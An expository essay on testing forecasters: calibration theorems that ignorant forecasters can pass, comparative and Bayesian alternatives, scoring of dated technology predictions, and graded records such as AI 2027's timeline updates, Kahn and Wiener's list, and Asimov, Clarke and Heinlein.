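Given enough time, a true expert will therefore pass the test, but so can a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that such a forecaster can pass whatever the weather does by choosing some forecasts at random. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, their report came out in 1991, and several journals rejected it on the ground that it "cannot be true."

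The random choices are essential. Without them, an opponent who controls the weather and knows the forecaster's method could work out tomorrow's forecast, keep it dry whenever the forecast is 50% or more, and make it rain whenever the forecast is lower. The forecaster would be badly miscalibrated. Oakes (1985) gave a similar proof, in which the true chance of rain always differs from the announced forecast. A forecaster who picks at random can prevent this, because the opponent has to choose the weather without knowing the result of the draw.

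Hart's proof starts with an easier case, in which the opponent has to reveal the whole plan in advance, including any coin tosses it involves. If the plan gives tomorrow a 68% chance of rain, the forecaster rounds this to 70%. It would rain on roughly 70% of many such days, so the forecaster has a good reply to every possible plan.

The forecaster doesn't know the plan. But in 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which covers two-player games with a finite number of moves in which both players may randomise. In these games, if every plan has a good reply, then a single randomised strategy does well against all plans. Hart remarks that this is usually bad logic, since every child has a mother but no one is the mother of all children. Rock-paper-scissors is a game where it works. A player who knew the opponent's habits could always at least break even on average, and a player who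 knows nothing can do the same by choosing each move at random a third of the time.

This proof shows that a strategy exists without saying what it is. Pomatto, in *Calibration and Approachability*, a set of lecture slides, gives a simple one. The forecaster may say only 25% or 75%. She passes if it rains on no more than half of her 25% days and on at least half of her 75% days. Each evening she works out two errors:

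- the excess, which is how many more of her 25% days were rainy than half of them
- the shortfall, which is how many fewer of her 75% days were rainy than half of them

The forecaster says 75% if there is no shortfall, and 25% if there is a shortfall but no excess. If there are both, she chooses at random, and the worse one forecast has done, the more likely she is to pick the other. Suppose she has said 25% on 60 days, 36 of them rainy, and 75% on 40 days, 18 of them rainy. The excess is 6, because 36 is 6 more than half of 60, and the shortfall is 2, because 18 is 2 less than half of 40. She therefore says 25% with probability 2/8 and 75% with probability 6/8.

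This works because the sum of the squared errors, now 6² + 2² = 40, grows slowly. If it rains tomorrow, a forecast of 25% increases the excess by half a day, which adds 6 + ¼ to the sum, while a forecast of 75% reduces the shortfall by half a day, which subtracts 2 − ¼. She makes these forecasts with probabilities 2/8 and 6/8, so the expected change is 2/8 × 6¼ − 6/8 × 1¾ = ¼. If it stays dry, the signs reverse, and the expected change is again ¼. Either way, the sum grows by no more than a quarter a day on average. After 10,000 days it should be no more than about 2,500, so neither error will typically exceed 50 days, or half of one percent of the total. In *Forecast Hedging and Calibration*, Foster and Hart call this approach "forecast hedging" and describe it as choosing forecasts so that the expected track record can only improve.

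Nothing in the recipe refers to clouds, pressure or the season. It uses only the forecaster's own past errors.

### Tougher tests

An obvious fix is to check for patterns. If the weather repeatedly goes dry, dry, wet, wet, someone who says 50% every day is calibrated overall, on odd days and on even days, but not on days that follow two dry ones. According to Foster and Vohra's review, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that an ignorant forecaster can simultaneously pass every such check that a computer program could carry out. The forecasts will agree with past results whenever they are checked, but may still be useless for predicting the future.

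In the same year Alvaro Sandroni proved a more general result. It applies to any test that reaches a verdict in a finite time and that a forecaster who states the true probabilities will pass at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. Somebody who knows only how the test works can pass it with a probability as close to 95% as they like, on any data. The proof uses the same trick. If the opponent revealed the plan for generating the data, the forecaster could pass at least 95% of the time by announcing the plan's probabilities. Since the forecaster has a good reply to every plan, a version of the minimax theorem implies that a single randomized strategy works against all of them.

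Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended this result to tests that may need infinite time to pass a forecaster but reject in finite time and use only the forecasts actually made. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) surveys the many results of this kind. Keeping the test secret doesn't help much, since the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known ones.

A proper score has the same problem if there is only one forecaster. A Brier score of 0.25 is the best anyone can expect on coin tosses, but it would be very poor on eclipses. To judge whether a score is good, the examiner has to know how predictable the events were, and examiners often need an expert to tell them that.

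Pomatto (2019), in *Testable Forecasts*, gives an example of a test that an ignorant forecaster can pass even on a short record. An examiner has a set of benchmark probabilities and passes anyone whose forecasts gave the actual sequence of outcomes a higher probability than the benchmark did. The ignorant forecaster copies the benchmark, picks one possible sequence at random, declares it impossible and spreads its probability over the rest. Every other sequence then has a slightly higher probability under her forecasts than under the benchmark. With 20 yes-or-no events there are 1,048,576 possible sequences, and she fails only if the one she ruled out happens.

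The examiner can easily stop this trick by requiring the forecaster to beat the benchmark by a wide margin, say by giving the actual outcomes 20 times the probability that the benchmark gave them. If the benchmark is right, no strategy manages that more than 5% of the time. But then an expert who agrees with the benchmark also fails. All these theorems depend on a very strict condition, that a true expert must pass no matter what the truth is, and most ways around the theorems relax that condition.

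### Ways round the theorems

The most practical reply is to test forecasters against each other. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, look at the months in which one forecaster gives a 40% chance of higher unemployment and another gives 30%. Unemployment can't rise in both 40% and 30% of those months, so if the pair disagree often enough, at least one must fail. A true expert passes whatever the others do, and an impostor tested alongside a true expert fails except in a set of cases that is small in a topological sense, which doesn't quite mean unlikely.

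Telling experts from impostors is harder if all the forecasters may be impostors. Feinberg and Stewart offer a stricter version of the test that two impostors can't both pass, again with small exceptions. But some true experts fail it, and impostors who coordinate their forecasts can pass it. Even the original test may take a very long time.

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proposed a quicker comparison in 2008. They multiply together the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what happened, and favour the forecaster with the larger product. The ratio of the two products is a likelihood ratio, and its logarithm is the difference between the forecasters' total logarithmic scores. For example, Yudkowsky gave 16% and Christiano 8% for the mathematical olympiad, so that question favours Yudkowsky by two to one, which is weak evidence. This method always produces a winner, even when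 the forecasters are nearly level or both ignorant. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) therefore allows a third verdict, "inconclusive," and judges of technology forecasters would need it often.

Another reply gives the examiner some beliefs about the world. Silva (2020), in *An informational Ponzi-scheme*, has a simple example. A forecaster states the chance of rain tomorrow and passes if the side she favoured turns out right. In the worst case the true chance is 50%, and then a real expert passes half the time, no more often than an impostor who guesses. On that basis the test is worthless. But suppose the examiner thinks every chance from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. A real expert will then pass three-quarters of the time on average, and the impostor still half. If the examiner started at even odds, a failure raises the probability that the forecaster is an impostor to two-thirds. (Silva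 puts it at three-quarters, which seems to be a slip.)

The earlier calculations about hard and easy questions also started from an estimate of how informed people perform. Theorems about the worst case don't limit what someone with such an estimate can conclude, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the estimate.

In *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, Stewart (2009) turns this into a full test. The examiner also makes forecasts and updates them as results come in. An expert passes by assigning higher probabilities to the actual outcomes than the examiner did, while continuing to differ from the examiner's forecasts. According to the examiner's own beliefs, an impostor is certain to fail eventually. A true expert fails only if the examiner quickly learns the true probabilities without help, and then the examiner had little need for the expert. Pomatto reaches a similar conclusion for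 examiners who have a theory about what could be generating the data. If any reliable test exists, one of the best compares the expert with an imaginary outsider who starts with that theory and learns only from the results. Tetlock's comparison of experts with simple rules was a rough version of this test.

Silva mainly warns that a good record can mislead. An impostor with a reputation attracts clients and uses what they tell her to advise later ones. Silva draws on the oracle at Delphi, whose priests heard from rulers all over the Greek world. Their advice may have been good, and no amount of checking it would have shown that it didn't come from Apollo. Someone who talks every week to the people running AI laboratories could similarly forecast product releases very well with little understanding of the technology.

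Experts can also differ from impostors in what they can find out. In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) define an expert as someone who knows where to look, and ask whether a contract could attract experts and deter everyone else. In their contract, the forecaster receives a payment, names the outcome she thinks least likely, and pays a penalty if it happens.

In their example, two theories each give a different one of two outcomes a 75% chance. An expert can run a pilot study that points to the right theory 75% of the time. Someone who can't run the study and finds both theories equally plausible will pay the penalty half the time. An expert who runs it and names the outcome it suggests is less likely will pay only three-eighths of the time. Suppose the payment is $35, the penalty is $80 and the study costs $3 (these amounts are invented). The expert expects to make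 35 − 30 − 3 = $2 and accepts, while the other person expects to lose 40 − 35 = $5 and declines.

Among people who can't learn, the contract deters those who know they are unsure but not those who are overconfident. An impostor who is sure of one theory thinks the penalty will come only a quarter of the time, so he expects to make $15 and signs. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to all experts can deter every impostor, regardless of belief.

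In *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), Olszewski and Sandroni had earlier designed a test that impostors can't be certain of passing. It also relies on deterring impostors from taking it. They claim that an ignorant forecaster who fears the worst will refuse the test, but not that one who takes it will probably fail.

Impostors are also limited by what they can compute. In 2009, Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra described a test in which the outcomes encode a large number followed by its factors. The test runs quickly, but passing it without knowledge would require a fast way to factor such numbers, and much commercial encryption depends on nobody having one. A real impostor is unlikely to face such a sequence, but the example shows that a strategy can exist in theory but require too much computation to use.

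Foster and Hart reply in *Calibeating* that we should stop using calibration to identify experts. They show that a listener who knows nothing about the subject can "calibeat" any forecaster by replacing each forecast with how often the event happened when the forecaster said the same thing before. If 9 of C's first 10 "certain" events happened, the listener reads the next "certain" as 90%. In the long run, the listener's Brier score is better than the forecaster's by at least the forecaster's calibration error, whatever the events turn out to be. Calibration therefore can't be what makes an expert worth consulting, since anyone can supply it afterwards, while the discrimination has to come from the expert.

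### Twenty predictions

Most of these theorems concern long sequences of similar events, and a technology expert may have made twenty predictions in a career. The strategies that defeat calibration tests are hardly a concern with so few. A forecaster using them must learn the result of each forecast before making the next, so nobody could use them on twenty predictions about 2035 made in the same week. They also take many forecasts to work well. Hart shows that 1,000 are enough for an ignorant forecaster to bring the expected calibration error down to 10 percentage points. With twenty, the inequalities in his proof guarantee only that the expected error is at most about 35 points, which is still a large error.

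But twenty predictions are also too few for an honest expert to show good calibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated expert gives ten of them a 70% chance each. There is still about a 30% chance that five or fewer come true, or nine or more, which would put the observed frequency at least 20 points off.

Calibration is even harder to judge when predictions rest on a shared assumption. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that forecasters who don't learn the outcomes as they go should expect to be well calibrated only if they regard the events as independent. In the earlier example of ten predictions resting on one assumption, an informed expert would give each a 40% probability. But either none of them or about eight will come true, and the expert will look badly miscalibrated in both cases.

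Discrimination can show up much sooner. If A and B answered twenty questions like the ones in the example, B's probabilities would typically make the results about 300 times as likely as A's would, which is enough to convince most people that B discriminates better. Real rivals are usually closer, and telling them apart can then take well over a hundred questions. C sorts as well as B but would have an 88% chance of at least one "certain" error in twenty, and a single such error would rule C out on this measure. A judge who wants to know what C understands should make C's probabilities less extreme before comparing them with others'.

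With such a short record, a forecaster can cheat much more easily by choosing the questions than by randomising the answers. They could give 99% to ten almost certain events, such as next year's phones having faster chips, and 50% to ten coin tosses. The record would probably look well calibrated, and its Brier score would be around 0.125, not much worse than B's. Having someone else choose the questions and put the same ones to every forecaster would prevent this.

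## Being wrong about the date

Most famous technology forecasts give a date and no probability. They are awkward to score, because the event may still be on its way when critics give their verdict. When an event doesn't arrive on the date a forecaster gave, one of four things is true:

- It came late. A computer beat the world chess champion thirty years after Simon's deadline.
- It came early. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis 33 years before the date in the Metaculus forecast.
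- It has not come yet. Simon's deadline for machines that could do any human work passed 41 years ago.
- It can no longer come. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car programme, said his team was committed to making sure that his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence at 16. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions counts this as a failure, and no later success with driverless cars can change that, because the son is now in his twenties.

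The last two cases can be hard to tell apart. A reader commenting on *Futurism's Track Record*, a blog post about old technology forecasts, recalls that many authors once expected airships to change warfare. It is physically possible to build a fleet of airships today, but aeroplanes took over their military role.

Leaving out events that haven't happened yet also distorts the average error. Suppose a forecaster expected ten inventions by 2020, and three of them arrived in 2022. A grader who looks only at those three will find an average delay of two years. The other seven are already six years late, and their final delays are unknown.

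### A date stands for a distribution

People who name a year for an invention usually have a spread of dates in mind, which the year summarises. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the whole spread for an "Automated Coder," an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

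| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three forecasts extend further after the median than before it. Lifland's 10% date is about two and a half years before his median, while his 90% date is forty years after it. An invention can't arrive before today, but obstacles can delay it almost indefinitely.

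When a forecast's probabilities peak early and then trail off over many later years, the median (the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened) usually comes later than the mode (the single most likely year). Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and a smaller chance in each later year. Her mode is 2027 and her median is the end of 2029. She can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while thinking it 80% likely that the event will happen in some other year.

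Statisticians often grade such forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score. The grader asks of every date whether the event had happened by then, squares the difference between the forecaster's probability and the answer, and adds up the squares:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − H(x)]² dx

F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to the event happening by date x. H(x) is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. The score adds up the Brier scores for every possible deadline, so it is also a proper score, and lower is better. If a forecaster is certain of one date, the score is the number of years between that date and the event.

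For example, one forecaster is certain that an event will happen exactly 14 years from now. Another gives a 25% chance each to years 8, 12, 16 and 20. If the event happens in year 16, the first forecaster's penalty is 2. The second gave a 25% chance that the event would have happened by any point between years 8 and 12, which adds 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 to his penalty. His 50% chance for years 12 to 16 adds 4 × 0.5² = 1. For years 16 to 20 he gave 75%, which was 25 points too low and adds 0.25, for a total of 1.5.

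| Event happens in | Year 14 | Year 16 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of year 14 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Spread over four dates | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Naming a single date wins only if the event comes within a year and a half of it.

A grader can start adding up the score before the event happens. If nothing has happened by year 18, the forecaster who was certain of year 14 has already lost 4 points, and the other has lost about 2.4. For an event that may never happen, the total can grow forever, so graders have to choose a date to stop.

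### Ten years or thirty

The ranking of two forecasters can change before the event happens, and again on the day it does. Suppose one forecaster's median for an invention is 10 years and another's is 30. Each thinks the chance of the invention arriving in the next year stays constant until it arrives. Waiting times then follow an exponential distribution, and the probability that the invention hasn't arrived after t years is 2^(−t/m), where m is the forecaster's median.

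The forecaster who expected the invention sooner gave it a 2^(−1.5), or 35%, chance of taking more than 15 years, and the other gave it a 2^(−0.5), or 71%, chance. After 15 years without the invention, the evidence favours the second forecaster by 2 to 1.

Now suppose the invention arrives 16 years after the forecasts. The forecaster who expected it sooner gave a 33% chance of waiting that long, while the other gave 69%, which still counts against her. But she also thought the invention three times as likely to arrive at any given moment. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.33 ÷ 0.69 × 3 ≈ 1.4, so the evidence now favours her by about 1.4 to 1, even though the invention came six years after her median.

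Both verdicts were correct when people reached them. On these assumptions, each year without the invention is evidence for the slower forecaster. If the invention arrives within about 24 years, the evidence as a whole favours the faster one, while a later arrival only reduces the slower one's lead. Deep Blue's victory came about forty years after Simon's 1957 talk. If his ten years had been a median and a rival's had been thirty, the evidence would have favoured the rival by about 6 to 1 just before the match and 2 to 1 just after it.

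So a critic who judges a forecaster the day after a missed deadline and an admirer who waits for the invention can apply the same rule and reach opposite conclusions. The result also depends on how wide each forecast was. An arrival in year 16 helps the faster forecaster only because her distribution gave substantial probability to one that late. If she had been confident in "nine to eleven years," it wouldn't have helped her.

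### "I was only off on timing"

Forecasters who get the date wrong often say they were right about everything else. Tetlock heard this from experts on world politics. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, summarises his 2005 book and lists "off on timing" among the defences he catalogued, along with close calls and bad luck.

In the book, the hedgehogs, who explained most things with one big theory, used such defences more than the foxes did and changed their minds less after a failure. Tetlock (1998) had earlier studied a related excuse, that the predicted event nearly happened, in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*. Experts who strongly preferred simplicity and settled answers were especially ready to accept that history had almost gone their way and to reject the idea that it had almost gone against them. One way to test a forecaster who pleads bad timing is therefore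 to ask whether they would accept the same excuse from a rival.

But the forecasters who most often say they only got the date wrong can still be right about that. *Futurism's Track Record* looks back at many old predictions and reports one reader's impression, not a count, that futurists are far better at predicting what will be technically feasible than when, and that they are often too early. If that is right, a wrong date is a normal way for a well-informed forecast to fail. A steady bias in dates is also easy to correct. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that a listener would have done well to take AI company leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months.

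Four questions help to separate an honest plea of bad timing from an excuse. The chess forecast is a good case to try them on. When Simon and Newell printed it in 1958, it included the condition "unless the rules bar it from competition." (Taken literally, that clause might excuse them entirely, since Kasparov's title was not at stake in the match with Deep Blue and the world championship is for humans. Hardly anyone reads the forecast that way.)

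When a forecast misses its date, we can still check whether the event came about in the way the forecaster said it would. Simon and Newell were wrong about the method as well as the date. They were working on programs that used rules of thumb to pick out a few promising moves, much as a human player does. Deep Blue had a great deal of chess knowledge built in, but it won largely by examining some 200 million positions a second on specially designed chips.

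A forecaster's claim to have been wrong only about the date is more plausible if the intermediate steps have occurred. In 1968, according to The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, the best chess programs were still well below master level. A program reached that level in 1983, and another beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988. The claim was therefore weak in 1968 and quite strong twenty years later. It is easier to assess when the forecaster has named the steps beforehand. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a dated prediction of very powerful AI, but complains that the company didn't also predict what would happen on the way.

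One test of a forecaster's understanding is whether they changed their method after the miss, or when a miss became likely. Simon does poorly on this test. By 1965, eight of the ten years in his forecast had passed and no program played close to the level of the world chess champion, yet he repeated in print that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years.

A forecaster who says in 1990 that an invention is twenty years away, and says the same in 2010, looks bad but may be honest. Someone who believes the chance of the invention arriving is the same every year, like the two forecasters with medians of 10 and 30 years, should give the same waiting time until it arrives. But that person is admitting that they see no sign of it getting closer. A forecaster who claims to see progress should predict a date that stays the same or moves earlier.

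### Always twenty years away

People have long joked that human-level AI is always twenty years away. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the joke on 257 AI predictions that two researchers had collected for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. Of these, 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, included a date for the arrival of human-level AI. Experts' dates were about as spread out as everyone else's.

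Armstrong reduced each statement to one year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year someone gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. If someone gave a date only for partial or superhuman AI, he used that date unchanged. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. Armstrong and colleagues later reported that over a third of all the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern.

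A popular explanation for dates about twenty years off is that they make the work sound important but come too late to embarrass anyone during their career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a rival theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, but found little support for it. Of the 55 predictors whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 gave a date within five years of their expected death.

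Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and others rested on a mistake, as they agreed. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded how people reached their predictions, in which "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and three others were counted in both groups. The similar spreads, 26 years for experts and 27 for others, therefore can't show whether knowing about AI narrows the range of dates people give.

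Armstrong then sorted the predictors again, this time by what they worked on:

| | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Each group is small, but the groups no longer look alike. People trying to build a general AI expected it soonest, which could be because they had better information or because optimists are more likely to choose such work.

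The database had other faults. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version by a research group that studies AI forecasts, has 65 predictions instead of 95. The group removed duplicates, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, material that seemed to have been collected in a biased way, and survey results that had counted as one person's prediction. The 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, for example, appears to have had the same weight as a single individual's prediction. Using midpoints also distorted some comparisons. Someone who expects AI "in about 100 years" and someone who expects it "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same, but the midpoint rule puts them fifty years apart.

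Selection is the harder problem, because the database contains only people who chose to make predictions. AI Impacts found that surveys of similar people gave dates roughly a decade later than those in the database. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* concludes that predictions about AI are probably less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative.

The cleaned data still gives the joke some support, because later predictions didn't give shorter waits than earlier ones (the correlation between the year of a prediction and the predicted number of years until AI was 0.13). If people had been watching AI get steadily closer, the waits should have shrunk. However, most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so there was little time for a decline to show. The database also provides little evidence on whether any one forecaster's date kept receding,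 since nearly all of its entries come from different people. Finding that out requires recording the same forecaster's dates for years.

### AI 2027

Two of the people behind *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent forecast of this kind, have published such records. The April 2025 scenario described month by month how AI might automate AI research and become vastly more capable than people by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI. He, Eli Lifland and others run the AI Futures Project, which has been grading the scenario since it was published.

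Many readers took the title as a prediction that superhuman AI would arrive in 2027. A note added to the scenario's website that November explains that 2027 was the authors' most likely year and that their medians were later. Scott Alexander, a co-author, had already said nearly the same on publication. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he explained that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. They left the story in 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, and "because it would be annoying to change." He suggested thinking of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario," which means there was about an 80% chance that reality would be slower.

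In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland gave another reason for care. He and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, but each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. Adding detail is reasonable if the purpose is to give readers something concrete to check, but readers should not judge the scenario as if its authors expected every part of it to happen.

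Newspapers confused the mode with the median in early 2026. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes several articles for comparing the old mode with newer medians. By then, Kokotajlo's median for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work was December 2030. Comparing that date with the 2027 mode made his forecast seem to have slipped by about three and a half years, when his median had slipped by about two and a half since *AI 2027* was published.

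The same post gives both men's medians over time. Kokotajlo's was about 2070 in 2018, 2030 in late 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Over the next three years it moved about three and a half years later, so in that period his date did recede as fast as time passed. Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then rose to 2035 by January 2026. Anyone applying the test that month would have had reason to be suspicious of both. But the dates soon moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027.

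The AI Futures Project grades its AI 2027 scenario by comparing the pace of real events with the scenario's pace. In February 2026, its *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the events set in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, had reached 74.5% by mid-2025, against a predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Most of the non-numerical predictions were on schedule.

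In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the rise may come from dropping the older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had come out badly. They are also scoring their own predictions, although in February they chose the less flattering of two averages. Averaging every prediction separately would have given 75%, but seven of the fifteen were about computing power, so they averaged by category instead. Todd, who is outside the group, counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period. He points out that the largest AI company in it earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

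A single figure for pace, such as 75%, can't describe predictions that were wrong about what would happen, not just when. In the scenario, the Chinese government brings the country's AI companies together in mid-2026, but the forecasters saw no sign of this in August. The scenario also puts one American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but they put the real lead at two months or less.

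Three months later the assessment changed again. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. All of them now expect an AI that can replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development.

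The result makes the 2025 scenario look better but counts against the authors' own model. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the August version put the chance of so much acceleration by November below 4%. They admit this and list possible reasons, but reach no firm conclusion.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks people are changing their minds too quickly. He had largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier article, but he objects that they are about AI speeding up AI research. They don't show that an AI good at research would soon be good at everything else, which is the step that people with later dates doubt. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration. This seems right, and it limits how much anyone should conclude from being five months ahead on one measure.

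*AI 2027* does better than Simon on the four questions. It describes how the acceleration would happen, many of the early steps have occurred, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors have repeatedly changed their methods in public. For three years Kokotajlo kept moving his date later, and then he moved it earlier. The scenario's most important events aren't due until 2027, so it could still fall into any of the four groups at the start of this section, and any assessment before then is provisional.

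### Decisions that need the date

How much a timing error matters depends on how someone plans to use the forecast. In August 2026, a programmer might have considered taking a two-year course that would be worthless once an Automated Coder existed. Kokotajlo put the chance of one arriving before the course ended above 50%, while Halstead and Lifland put it below 50%. The programmer would have had to decide whose forecast to believe, and an error of two years could have made the course a waste of money.

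A government considering a safety law that would take three years to bring into force had an easier decision. All three forecasters gave the Automated Coder a large chance of arriving before August 2029, from just under half for Lifland to well over half for Kokotajlo. If the law was worth having, each forecast was a reason to start at once. If the Automated Coder arrived in 2035 instead, the country would have had its law a few years early, which might do little harm.

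Other preparations do not last as long. Money, staff and public patience run out, and people who have prepared for a false alarm may ignore the next warning. Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists was dangerous because a hospital that followed it could not have trained new ones quickly when it turned out to need them.

The chess forecast would have been useful to people whose decisions didn't depend on the exact date. A chess federation deciding in 1958 whether to let machines into its tournaments would have needed to know only that strong programs would come eventually. But a company that borrowed money to sell a champion program by 1968 would have gone bankrupt decades before Deep Blue won.

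## What scored records of technology forecasters show

To decide how much a failed forecast should count, a critic needs to know how often informed people fail. Single famous forecasts can't show that, but several researchers have graded whole lists of forecasts, including the failures.

One of the oldest scored sets of forecasts is the list of 100 innovations that Kahn and Wiener expected by the year 2000. Their 1967 book made Kahn the leading futurist of his day. In 2002 Richard Albright had eight people with backgrounds in science and industry mark the forecasts independently. According to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), the marks ran from 1 to 5: "Bingo" and "Okay" for forecasts that had come true, then "Not Yet," "Oops" and "What?" A forecast passed if its average mark was 2 or lower. This is strict, because one "Not Yet" and seven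 marks of "Okay" make a fail. About 45% of the forecasts passed according to Muehlhauser, and about 40% according to another summary of the same panel.

Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, business computers and satellite broadcasts to people's homes. Unlike most other fields, computing had steady trends that forecasters could extend.

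Of the four worst-rated forecasts, two were about human hibernation, one was about using nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and one was about cheap missile defence. The last two were close to Kahn's specialty. He clearly understood nuclear weapons, but he may have expected too much of them because he had worked on them for so long. The American nuclear excavation programme also ended partly because of fallout and public opposition, which a strategist has no special ability to predict.

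The list is better evidence of overconfidence. Kahn and Wiener wrote that some responsible person could be found to call each innovation very likely by 2000, and that they themselves probably shared this opinion in 90% to 95% of cases. It isn't obvious that they expected at least 90 of the 100 innovations to arrive, but Muehlhauser found a good reason to read them that way. They gave odds as high as 5 to 1 in favour, or 83%, to innovations on a separate list of 25 "less likely" ones, so they must have thought the first hundred were likelier than that. Their expectations were slightly too high for computers and much too high for everything else.

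Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory found a similar split in 2018, when they graded forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. They called the overall accuracy "quite high," but forecasts about gathering and processing information did significantly better than those about physical effects, such as new weapons. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, quotes 76% overall accuracy for one such study and 37% for another, and the higher figure fits Kott and Perconti's description. As he says, it's hard to interpret either number without knowing how difficult the forecasts were. Nobody asked a group of informed people in 1967 how likely Kahn and Wiener's innovations were, so we can't tell whether 45% was a good score.

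### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, wanted to answer people who say that nobody can foresee the distant future. He asked Arb Research, a small research firm, to grade three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories and not for having been right. (This may not remove the selection entirely, since stories that guess the future badly may also date badly.)

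Arb's report, Leech (2022), *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, covers only the three writers' nonfiction. The team searched 475 files, about a third of that nonfiction, and contractors marked each prediction as right, wrong, or ambiguous, a category that included near misses. They also rated its difficulty from 1, for things everyone already knew, to 5, for things no trend suggested. Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually assumed the author's average. The table uses Karnofsky's figures for predictions at least 30 years ahead. Its percentages leave out the ambiguous cases, and the row on the economy and culture is the total minus the purely technical predictions.

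| | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 23 | 129 | 19 |
| Wrong | 29 | 148 | 41 |
| Ambiguous or near miss | 14 | 48 | 7 |
| Share right, all predictions | 44% | 47% | 32% |
| Share right, what technology could do | 73% | 51% | 41% |
| Share right, its effects on the economy and culture | 32% | 40% | 19% |
| Share right, difficult predictions | 48% | 58% | 6% |

Asimov correctly predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read passages from books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke correctly expected that people would be able to reach their friends anywhere on earth without knowing their friends' location, but he also expected robot explorers all over Mars by 1983. Heinlein did badly on anything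 difficult, and many of his correct predictions were like the one that there would be no time travel. He predicted both that people would have conquered the common cold and that they would still be looking for a cure.

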